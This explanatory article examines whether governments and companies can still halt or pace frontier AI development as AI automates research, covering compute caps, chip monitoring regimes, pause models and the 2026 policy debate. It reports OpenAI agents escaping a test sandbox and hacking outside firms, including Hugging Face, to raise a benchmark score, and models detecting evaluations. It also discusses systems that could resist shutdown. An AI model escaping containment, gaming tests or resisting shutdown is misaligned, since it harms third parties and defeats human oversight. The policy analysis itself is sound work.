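# Declining human leverage to halt AI development as AI research is automated

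## What halting AI development would involve

AI development is the work of building new AI systems, above all the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A halt stops some stated part of that work, either for a set time or with no end date. A pause is a halt meant to be temporary, and pacing limits how fast the abilities of AI models improve while the work continues. All three became political issues in the United States during 2026, as the companies that build the strongest models reported that those models were doing more and more of the research behind the next generation. According to one argument, this trend makes a halt harder to achieve the longer people wait. Anyone who wants to stop AI development has to find out what is happening, reach a decision in time, enforce it and accept the losses it causes, and each of these may get harder as AI systems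 take over the research. How much harder depends largely on which part of the work is to be stopped and who is trying to stop it.

### How a company makes a frontier model

A handful of companies train the most capable general models, known as frontier models. The best-known in the United States are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google and Meta. Work on a new model starts with research, in which staff think of changes to the model's design, data or training method, test them in small experiments and keep the ones that help.

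The next step is training, which sets the weights, the very large file of numbers that makes up a finished model. Software feeds the model an enormous quantity of text and other data, checks its predictions against the data, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The long first stage, pretraining, gives the model its general abilities. It is the slowest and most expensive part of the process, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Shorter rounds of training afterwards teach the model to follow instructions and work through longer tasks.

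All of this takes compute, meaning the amount of calculation that AI chips carry out, or the stock of chips available for it. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips running together in giant data centres, as Rodriguez (2026) explains in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode. Running the finished model to answer a question or write a program, which is called inference, takes far less compute per copy, though the total grows large when millions of people use the product. A company that stops training therefore still has its weights and can go on using them. Someone who steals the weights can also run the model on a fairly modest number of chips, without being able to make another like it. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated clusters of machines for this reason.

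Staff then test how useful the model is and how dangerous it could be, for instance whether it can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. Before release, the company's own engineers also use the model in their work, which is called internal deployment. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a US policy think tank, write that AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. The strongest model in existence at any given time is therefore probably one that the public cannot use.

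Internal deployment matters more than it used to because of automated AI research, in which AI systems do the coding, experiments and design work that lead to better AI systems. Fist and Khan divide this work into software engineering and "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, and they find the evidence of fast progress clearer for engineering. On taste, they cite an Anthropic project in which the company's models worked on an open problem in AI safety for five to seven days, roughly as long as two human researchers did. The models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%. This result covers only one problem, and Anthropic, which sells the models, ran the comparison. Rodriguez quotes OpenAI's claim that its agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) put in about three days of work for every day that its human researchers work. That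 figure doesn't measure how useful the agents' work was.

The complete version of this process, in which an AI system builds its successor with no human involvement, is called recursive self-improvement. Nobody claims to have achieved it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November 2026 that models could not yet do it but might be able to "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Fist and Khan also list reasons why automating AI research might not speed it up much, including a shortage of compute and diminishing returns to research effort.

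### What can be halted

The narrowest halt would stop a single training run. Anthropic did this when it postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Its smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the delay. Any halt of this kind is partly offset in the same way, because researchers apply what they learn during the pause to the run when it starts.

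A wider halt would cover every company's large training runs. Rodriguez describes two ways to write such a rule. One is a ceiling on the compute that anyone may use to train a single model, which the authorities would raise slowly. The other is a checkpoint, which would let companies carry on until a model reaches some dangerous level of ability and then require them to show that they can control it before making it more capable. She sees problems with both. Engineers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips, so the same ceiling would allow more capable models over time. A checkpoint tends to take effect once a nearly dangerous model already exists and someone could steal it. It also relies on safety tests, and when outside researchers tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the model recognized around half the time that it was being tested.

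A cruder proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in June 2026. It would pause construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards. It would not stop companies from using chips they already own, and an executive quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) expects capacity already under construction to keep model upgrades on track through 2028. Fist and Khan object that such a ban would hold back ordinary uses of AI as well as research.

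Capability research is the experimental and design work that makes models more capable, including small experiments that a cap on large training runs would not cover. Stopping it requires distinguishing it from research that makes models safer, but the same experiment can serve both. Fist and Khan propose that the government identify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, then encourage companies to move people and chips from those activities into safety work and practical applications. Amodei's proposal, as described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, would bar a much more capable new model from helping to build later frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except on safety work. People and older models could continue the research during that period.

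A company, or a regulator with the right powers, could also bar staff from using the strongest models, or let them use these models only for testing. This would restrict automated research directly, because companies deploy new models internally to work on their successors. Delaying public release has no such effect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a company that holds a finished model back from the public for longer is not pacing, since its capabilities grow as fast as before.

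The last kind of halt would end public use by withdrawing products that people already have. Rodriguez observes that many people picture this when they hear "slow down AI", but that it is separate from halting the development of more powerful systems. If companies stopped building more powerful systems tomorrow, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would still work as they do today, because they run inference on existing weights. Businesses could keep finding new uses for them, and researchers could keep studying them.

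A government could halt one part of AI development without halting others. For example, it could forbid the release of a new model while its maker trains the next one, or forbid large training runs but still allow internal use of models. A proposal for "a pause" that does not name its target could mean any of these halts.

### Who could halt it

A company's leadership has the most direct control over its AI development. It can cancel a training run, block staff from using a model or withdraw a product, and both OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their own work during 2026. It can't make rivals pause, however, and Rodriguez estimates that a company pausing for a month today would lose about a month of ground to every competitor. He expects the loss to grow if a competitor's AI can do all of that competitor's research. An agreement among companies would spread the loss, but competition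 law is an obstacle to some forms of agreement. Amodei has asked for limited antitrust exemptions to let companies cooperate on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

The staff of these companies can refuse to do certain work, resign, or tell the public what they know. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". One resignation won't halt development, but a walkout by hundreds of researchers might, while the company still needs them.

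A government can regulate the companies, data centres and chips within its reach by requiring tests, forbidding training runs, refusing building permits or controlling chip exports. The United States has the most influence because so many of the leading companies are American, but American law does not bind a laboratory in China. A group of governments could cover every serious developer at once if each could check that the others were complying. The White House has taken a small step towards working with China through a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

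### Where the debate stands in late 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI systems would soon be able to build their own successors and suggested that companies might have to slow development down (Moon, *Anthropic proposes a global slowdown of AI development*, 2026). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of fast progress, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

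A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the total later passed 1,300. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both their companies endorsed it. The letter says that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much faster progress would then become. It asks the US government to back an international effort to develop the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it does not ask for a slowdown. Reece (2026) quotes a sentence from the letter on his blog, which says that society "may need" "the option to buy time".

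Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wrote that companies must now slow the rate at which they improve their models, though he had seen little sense in the idea in 2023. He gave two reasons: AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and the Hugging Face attack might have been catastrophic had the agents been more capable. His plan has three steps, which he did not insist on taking strictly in order:

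1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, its incidents and its training methods. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to this step at once.
2. Democratic coordination. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
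3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that those governments comply.

He added that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In the November sequel he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not get there first. He also outlined a federal law that would cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems improving AI systems, and pacing. The law would let regulators block a training run, internal use or release that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic began its own version of the speed limit, with a 14-day wait instead of the 60 to 90 days its chief executive recommends for everyone.

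OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company wants limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, which could rise as safety measures improve. It also wants developers to show adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

Some critics think this is far too little. Olle Häggström had likened AI development to driving fast through fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the sensible thing to do is stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he wrote that 14 days was so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless.

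The US administration opposes any slowdown. President Trump called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the reason most often heard in Washington: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is a real objection to a halt by one country, but a weaker one than it sounds. ChinaTalk's analysis estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and that the gap would be about twice as long if they could not follow the American laboratories closely. It concludes that limits on compute or automated research would use up much of the American lead but probably not all of it. That estimate is untested and depends on how long the limits last.

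The measures the administration has accepted are voluntary. On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. In October he set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It coordinates federal efforts to keep the United States ahead. On 3 December the task force met the companies and set deadlines of the end of the year for an internal team and an external auditor, and 31 January 2027 for a meeting of an independent board committee. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists these commitments and mentions none to slow down.

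Opinion outside the White House has moved the other way. In a September survey of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% said that AI was developing too quickly, though the question did not cover what they would do about it. Democrats won the November midterm elections and take control of both houses of Congress in January, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, but Trump could veto whatever they pass. Conservative commentator Bill O'Reilly has said that he would be surprised if Trump vetoed a law regulating AI, but IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) points out that this is O'Reilly's personal expectation and that Trump has made no such promise.

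## What leverage to halt means and the argument that it declines

Leverage to halt is what a given actor can do to stop or slow AI development to a stated degree, for a stated time, with consequences it would accept. Most of the dispute in Washington is about whether to slow AI development, which is a separate question from whether anyone could still do so if they changed their minds in a year or two. The US government could probably stop one company's training run for a month, but nobody could reliably stop every AI project in the world for twenty years. Between these extremes, an actor may have a lot of leverage for one kind of halt and none for another.

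A government can also have leverage it doesn't intend to use. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether major governments could still impose sufficient restrictions if they came to believe that further development was too dangerous. The question applies even to an administration that opposes any slowdown, since it could lose the ability to impose restrictions without noticing.

### Four conditions

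To have leverage, an actor must be able to do four things. It must know which models exist, what they can do and what their makers use them for. It must decide in time, which depends on its response lag, the time between an event and when a decision about it takes effect. It must enforce the decision on everyone it covers. And it must bear the resulting losses, including lost income, lost benefits to users and a weaker position against rivals who continue.

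Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that society needs only two things to control risky technologies in general, knowledge of the risk and the capacity to act on it. The four conditions break his "capacity" into parts, because a government may be able to act quickly without having the power to stop development, or may have that power but be unwilling to accept the losses.

An actor can often make up for weakness in one condition by accepting a greater sacrifice. For example, inspectors may be unable to tell whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or just answering customers' questions. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could switch off the centre's chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. The inspectors would no longer need to know what the chips were doing, but everyone would lose the services that ran on them.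 Parson describes something similar in nuclear power and aviation, where engineers cannot fully calculate the risk of a rare disaster and so build in several layers of protection, possibly more than they need. Difficulty in seeing, deciding or enforcing therefore tends to increase the sacrifice a halt requires, and the halt fails when that sacrifice is more than the actor will accept.

Leverage is the ability to halt AI development, as distinct from the will to halt it. In September, 64% of Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too quickly, but holding that view does not give them the means to act on it. Ability and will overlap in one respect, because a frightened actor will accept greater losses than a calm one. Comparing leverage in 2026 and 2028 therefore means asking what an actor could do in each year if it were equally convinced of the danger. Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee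 who writes on AI risk in a personal capacity, expects that political will might change dramatically once AI starts to transform daily life. He borrows the example of the Second World War, when the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people. A country that alarmed would accept losses from a halt that seem absurdly high today, but it would still have to find the chips.

Parson lists legal authority as one part of leverage, alongside technical competence, administrative capacity and political support. The US government has already shown that it has some legal authority. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went out of service for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 (Fortune, 2026). But being able to restrict who uses a product doesn't let officials see what its maker is doing with the next model.

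Leverage is about what people and institutions can do, so it also differs from whether an AI system lets its operators switch it off. For example, a government has no leverage over a perfectly obedient model that it doesn't know about. But a system that could copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown would reduce leverage, because it would defeat most enforcement. Barnett lists the release of such systems as one of fifteen ways governments could lose the option to restrain AI, and the other fourteen could happen even with AI systems that do exactly what their operators tell them.

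### Testing the definition

A company's leaders may be able to stop all training within the hour but unwilling to do so while rivals continue. They can see, decide and enforce, at least within the company, but they cannot bear the competitive disadvantage for long. Carlsmith describes two options for such a company. It can "burn a lead", slowing down for as long as it stays ahead, or it can drop out of the race, in which case the remaining companies create the same danger without it. The company therefore has leverage over its own work for about the length of its lead, and very little over AI development as a whole.

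Whether such a company stops depends on more than its will, because what it loses by stopping depends on what its rivals do. Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks this may be too gloomy, and gives an example with two countries and made-up numbers. If your country builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) first, the chance of human extinction is 50%. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60%. If both hold back, it falls to 10%. You are better off racing if the rival races, but if the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may not be worth that. A company or country with payoffs like these would stop once it could trust the others to stop, so whoever can provide that assurance has the leverage. Carlsmith acknowledges that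 the example fails if one of the players does not believe in the risk.

A government may have all the legal powers it needs and still learn of a dangerous model months after a company finished training it. It can forbid the model's release and the next training run, but ordering the company to delete the model would achieve less than it seems to. Barnett points out that training a frontier model usually leaves many copies on many chips, that the weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, and that nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. If the company's engineers used the model for research in the meantime, they also keep what they learned. The government's legal powers haven't changed, but some of the halts it could once have ordered are no longer possible.

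Suppose a government enforces a complete ban on training but leaves a model running that can do AI research. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI calculation) to train but only a few to run. The model could keep finding better training methods during the ban, and its maker would use them in the first training run afterwards. The government would therefore have full leverage to halt training but only partial leverage to halt AI development. Barnett concludes that it is far easier never to train such a model than to monitor every cluster that could run it.

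A halt can also work for only a limited time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries, one of them six months ahead. Both stop improving their models but keep adding chips, so their compute doubles every six months. Either could cheat by secretly restarting. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. By month 24, its additional compute would cut that to 5.74 months. As the leader has less time to detect and answer a secret restart, deterring one takes more monitoring, and from month 18.9 the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to month 31.8, and doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the start.

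Gan calls the calibration illustrative and took several of the main inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The more useful result is that leverage declines in the model even though neither country's AI improves during the pause, because growing chip stocks are enough to erode it. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, and thinks those years would be the most valuable for safety research. An eighteen-month pause would do almost nothing for someone who wants to prevent superintelligence permanently.

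### Collingridge's dilemma

The worry that people will lose control of a technology while they wait for evidence is older than modern AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that when a technology is new, people can still steer it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

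Parson explains how each half comes about. The effects of a technology only show up once people have built it, sold it and arranged their lives around it. By then it has owners, workers and customers who will defend it, as happens with energy systems. Genus and Stirling point to arguments in the book that later writers mostly ignore. Collingridge thought that competition between firms or countries made control harder, because competitors concentrate on improving the same thing and stop considering alternatives. He was also wary of projects with long lead times, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, because their mistakes are slow and expensive to correct. Frontier data centres have all of these features.

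Automated AI research differs from his examples because the technology takes part in its own development. Governments that wanted to stop a line of research could always act on the people doing it, and this still looks feasible for AI. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so a state would find it hard to recruit them into a secret project unnoticed. Once AI systems can do the research, rules aimed at human researchers achieve much less.

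Collingridge also assumed that people would eventually understand the technology, even if too late. That may not hold here either. Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with researchers at AI companies, universities and elsewhere about AI systems that automate AI research. In 17 transcripts, participants expressed the fear that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. These interviews record researchers' worries, which could be mistaken.

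The dilemma does not always hold, though. Parson found that industrial democracies had controlled many technological risks well since 1980. They usually succeeded where a technology, even a new one, did harm in a familiar way, or where a few competent organisations ran it and everyone agreed on the need for caution. They also managed some risky research well, as in the 1970s, when biologists paused early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, tightened their laboratory rules and then resumed. Parson thinks this was possible because the experts formed a small, close-knit group and public funders had a say over the work.

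AI research resembles these cases only in part. A few companies do most of the frontier work, but they compete with one another and private investors pay for it. Parson put AI among the hard cases because it is a loosely defined technology with many possible uses. Though he is optimistic, he considers late rules that catch up, as they did with car exhausts, a success only if nothing irreversible happens in between.

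### The argument

Applied to AI, the argument that leverage declines goes as follows:

1. Evidence may come that justifies a halt.
2. A halt needs all four conditions.
3. Each condition gets worse as AI systems do more of the research, unless somebody prevents it.
4. Some of these losses are irreversible.
5. Convincing evidence will arrive only after some of the losses have happened.

Normally, a government that adopts a good policy two years late loses only two years of benefits. If the argument is right, a government that delays a halt also ends up with a worse policy than it could have had at the start. Let *B* be the benefits lost while waiting, and let *V(t)* be the net value of the best halt still available after *t* years. The total loss from waiting is then *B* + *V(0)* − *V(t)*. With an ordinary delay, *V(t)* equals *V(0)*, so the loss is just *B*.

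Gan's model shows how the difference can arise. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it needs only 4.4 months to catch a halted leader, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A leader that delays an agreement until its rival has caught up on chips would therefore need that much more monitoring for the same agreement. *V(t)* might even fall to zero. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares this with a pandemic, where border closures are easiest to justify early, when people know least, because they may do little good once the disease has spread too far to contain.

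*V(t)* could also rise, because a government that knows more can aim a halt more precisely. Carlsmith adds that AI systems might help to build better tools for monitoring chips, and that more people may want to act. The argument that leverage declines therefore depends mostly on two empirical claims about 2026 and after, that the conditions get worse and that some losses are permanent. Barnett judges five of his fifteen pathways, including progress in algorithms, almost impossible to reverse, but he classes four as reversible.

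The argument needs only a weaker version of its third premise. A halt requires all four conditions, so one failure is enough to prevent it, provided that nobody can work around that failure. For example, better chip tracking would not enable a government to halt development if it could not find out what the models on those chips were doing.

### Could any evidence justify a halt?

The premise requires only that the evidence *may* come. Some people doubt that it ever will, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the research by independent experts, describes the probability of losing control of AI as particularly contested. But even someone who thinks the evidence is unlikely to come has reason to keep the option to halt if they give up little by doing so.

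A more serious objection is that a halt could do more harm than the danger it averts. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considered only the interests of people alive today. If safe superintelligence would greatly extend their lives, those who die during a delay miss that benefit. Bostrom found that a halt is usually worthwhile for these people only if it lasts a few years at most, even if their initial risk of dying from AI is 99%. How long a halt is worthwhile depends on how fast it reduces that risk.

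Carlsmith starts from the roughly 0.75% of people who die each year and assumes a 0.1% annual chance of some other catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples civilisation. On these figures, a halt is worth extending as long as it reduces the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. He thinks a halt could easily do this for several years, though maybe not for decades. Bostrom uses a 2.5% annual risk of death, which Carlsmith believes is too high. Under both calculations some halts could be worthwhile, which is all the premise requires, but a halt with no end date is harder to justify.

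The evidence might justify something milder than a halt, such as a slower pace or a ban on one kind of training. This makes little difference to the argument because, as Barnett notes, governments need largely the same machinery to slow or steer AI development as to stop it.

### Does convincing evidence come too late?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and difficult to assess. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an earlier, stronger expert warning that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible" if AI capabilities suddenly leap.

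The fifth premise is almost certainly true in a weak form. Researchers find better algorithms and companies sell more chips every month, so any evidence that arrives next year will arrive after some leverage has been lost. People dispute whether it will arrive after the decisive losses. The 2025 report supports this stronger claim only under certain conditions. It says that waiting for a clear risk of losing control might not leave enough time to prepare, at least if progress is extremely rapid and AI systems commonly hide their real aims from testers. Barnett argues, with fewer qualifications, that there are no clear points of no return, so governments may recognise one only after passing it.

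People can also delay when evidence counts as convincing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when demands for "evidence-based policy" helped to delay regulation and protect industry. With AI, the companies that would lose money from a halt also hold much of the evidence that could justify one. The paper lists 15 goals for regulation that would produce more evidence, rather than concluding that governments should act without it. A government that pursued these goals could make the premise less true.

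The best objection comes from Google DeepMind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that AI capabilities do not usually jump sharply as long as the inputs to AI development grow smoothly. Some risks can therefore wait, and safeguards will be much easier to design once engineers know how a dangerous capability arises. This is a reasonable case for deferring many problems, but the paper also says that the overall pace of progress may accelerate. If AI does the research, capabilities could rise smoothly with each unit of research and still rise very quickly over time, leaving governments less time to act. The paper also rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe.

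Another reply is to decide in advance what evidence will trigger a halt. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that companies test models for dangerous capabilities and, whenever a model fails, pause some of their research and notify other developers, who would pause too. This would cut the time spent arguing. But like the checkpoint Rodriguez describes, it relies on tests, and Barnett says benchmarks often miss important capabilities. It would also take effect only once a dangerous model exists, and an earlier trigger would have to rest on weaker evidence.

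The events of 2026 are evidence on both sides. The attack on Hugging Face came while governments still had considerable power to halt AI development. Altman and Amodei both talked of pacing development afterwards, but the attack did not persuade the president. Evidence has to convince every actor whose cooperation a halt requires, including the most sceptical, who may be convinced much later than the others.

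### Keeping the option and using it

Even if all five premises are true, it doesn't follow that anyone should halt AI development today. Under the third premise, the conditions get worse unless somebody prevents it, so a government could try to prevent it while development continues. Barnett recommends that governments do this by tracking AI chips, stopping chip manufacturing from spreading to more countries, developing ways to monitor what chips are doing, requiring companies to report on their models, and starting talks with China. These steps, he writes, "do not constitute a halt on AI development". Carlsmith calls this approach "building the brakes", and the employees asked for similar measures in their July letter.

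Carlsmith's main fear about building the capacity to halt AI is that a system strong enough to restrain AI everywhere would give dangerous power to whoever ran it. He also warns that a badly executed attempt at restraint could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. A government that faced such a backlash would probably have less leverage the next time.

The case for halting now needs a further premise. One possible premise is that continuing is already too dangerous, as critics such as Häggström appear to believe. Another is that nobody can keep the option to halt open while development continues, in which case preparing to halt becomes harder to distinguish from halting. Barnett considers a model catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a successor that could directly cause a catastrophe. He warns that rules permitting such a model may fail to preserve the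 option of restraint. If he is right, and if companies are as close to automating AI research as the July letter suggests they could be, keeping the option open already requires a narrow halt on training models that can do that research.

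## Enforcing a halt through control of chips

A ban on training a certain kind of model has to be enforced, and the most detailed proposals do this by controlling AI chips. AI development also depends on researchers, data and algorithms (the methods by which a model learns from data), but governments would find these hard to track. For example, one researcher can explain a better algorithm to another in conversation. Chips are easier to track because ten thousand of them need a building, a cooling system and a great deal of electricity.

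### Why chips

Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. Carlsmith points to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the circuits. According to Barnett, the fast memory that the chips need also comes from a handful of suppliers. He doesn't expect anyone to do without today's enormous factories soon, because new ways of making chips have usually taken decades to mature. A government that wants to know where next year's chips are going can start by asking a few manufacturers.

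Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find, though most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Governments can look for these centres using data on power consumption, supply-chain records, compulsory reports, inspections and whistleblowers. Barnett thinks that satellite images and analysis of the power grid could partly replace inspections at military sites, where governments are least willing to let foreigners in.

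Despite this concentration, a government with a small share of the world's chips may still have enough to train a dangerous model. Barnett reports that most chips are still in American data centres but that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Smugglers move some chips without leaving records. Barnett also worries that governments expecting a worldwide ban might stockpile chips in advance.

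### The proposed regime

Barnett takes his plan for a halt from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). He wrote it with three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence until it can be built safely. Few proposals describe enforcement in as much detail.

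The core of the agreement is a cap on training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip does). It forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. The cap is low by current standards. It would forbid training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model requires, and setting the cap too high could be disastrous.

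To enforce the cap, governments would find existing chips and gather them in monitored data centres. Anyone could still keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent in other chips, outside these sites. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025. Governments would also track new chips from the factory, and use export controls to keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from countries that had not joined.

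Inspectors would need to determine whether the chips at monitored sites were training new models or only running existing ones, which the agreement allows. At first, this would require continuing physical access. Tamper-resistant devices built into the chips might later do some of the monitoring and reduce the number of visits, but Barnett says that these are still prototypes and need to withstand attacks by governments. Owners might find ways to defeat the monitoring, and if enough governments suspected that they had, suspicion alone could undermine the agreement.

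The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, because companies that kept improving their algorithms could build more capable models without exceeding the cap. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research.

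The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each would check the other's compliance for itself. The START treaties are a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite mistrusting each other. Other countries would have to join too. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain only around six months, and that an agreement between the two powers without global enforcement might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

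Inspections are meant to catch secret violations, but they can't stop a country from openly leaving the agreement, expelling the inspectors and restarting its training runs. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the world's AI chips and the industry that makes them, after which such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this because everyone would lose existing AI services. The coalition would instead rely on sanctions, and in the worst case on disrupting the country's AI projects. Carlsmith suggests that countries could reassure one another by building approved data centres in places that are easy to attack. This would worry any government that feared a war with the other side.

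Scher and colleagues believe the regime would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today. They acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that AI progress could make the regime less effective.

### How better algorithms wear down the cap

A fixed cap on compute allows more capable models as algorithms improve, the weakness Rodriguez saw in it. Barnett describes two consequences. Companies could eventually train dangerous models in monitored data centres without exceeding the cap, so governments would have to lower it. People outside the monitored sites could also train such models on ever smaller groups of chips.

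Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes an international agency that could lower the limit to make up for better algorithms. A lower limit wouldn't help with chips that the agency can't find, and it would require governments to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which means the size of cluster that governments need to monitor falls by two-thirds each year. Their own 16-chip allowance would shrink to about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years. After three years, even a single chip would exceed the limit. If the trend continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could or should monitor them.

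A simple formula estimates how long a halt would last before a secret project could train a model that the cap was meant to prevent. Suppose the model currently requires a certain amount of compute, and the project has a share *s* of it. Each year, better algorithms divide the amount needed by *g*. After *T* years, the project needs 1/*g*ᵀ of the original amount, so it has enough when this equals *s*. Solving for *T* gives:

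*T* = ln(1/*s*) / ln(*g*)

The share *s* is measured against what the model requires, so a project with 1,000 chips has 10% of a 10,000-chip training run, no matter how many chips the rest of the world owns. The result depends heavily on *g*, which researchers estimate in different ways:

| Yearly gain (*g*) | Source | Time if *s* = 10% | Time if *s* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | Eight-month halving, used by Carlsmith | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
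| 6 | Efficiency doubling every 4.5 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 60 | Top of the range given by Barnett | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

Carlsmith's figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Across that interval, a project with 10% of the compute would need 1.4 to 3.9 years to reach the same performance, and one with 1% would need 2.8 to 7.8 years. The 4.5-month figure, which implies slightly more than a sixfold gain in efficiency each year, comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Amodei's colleague Jack Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki are among its co-authors.

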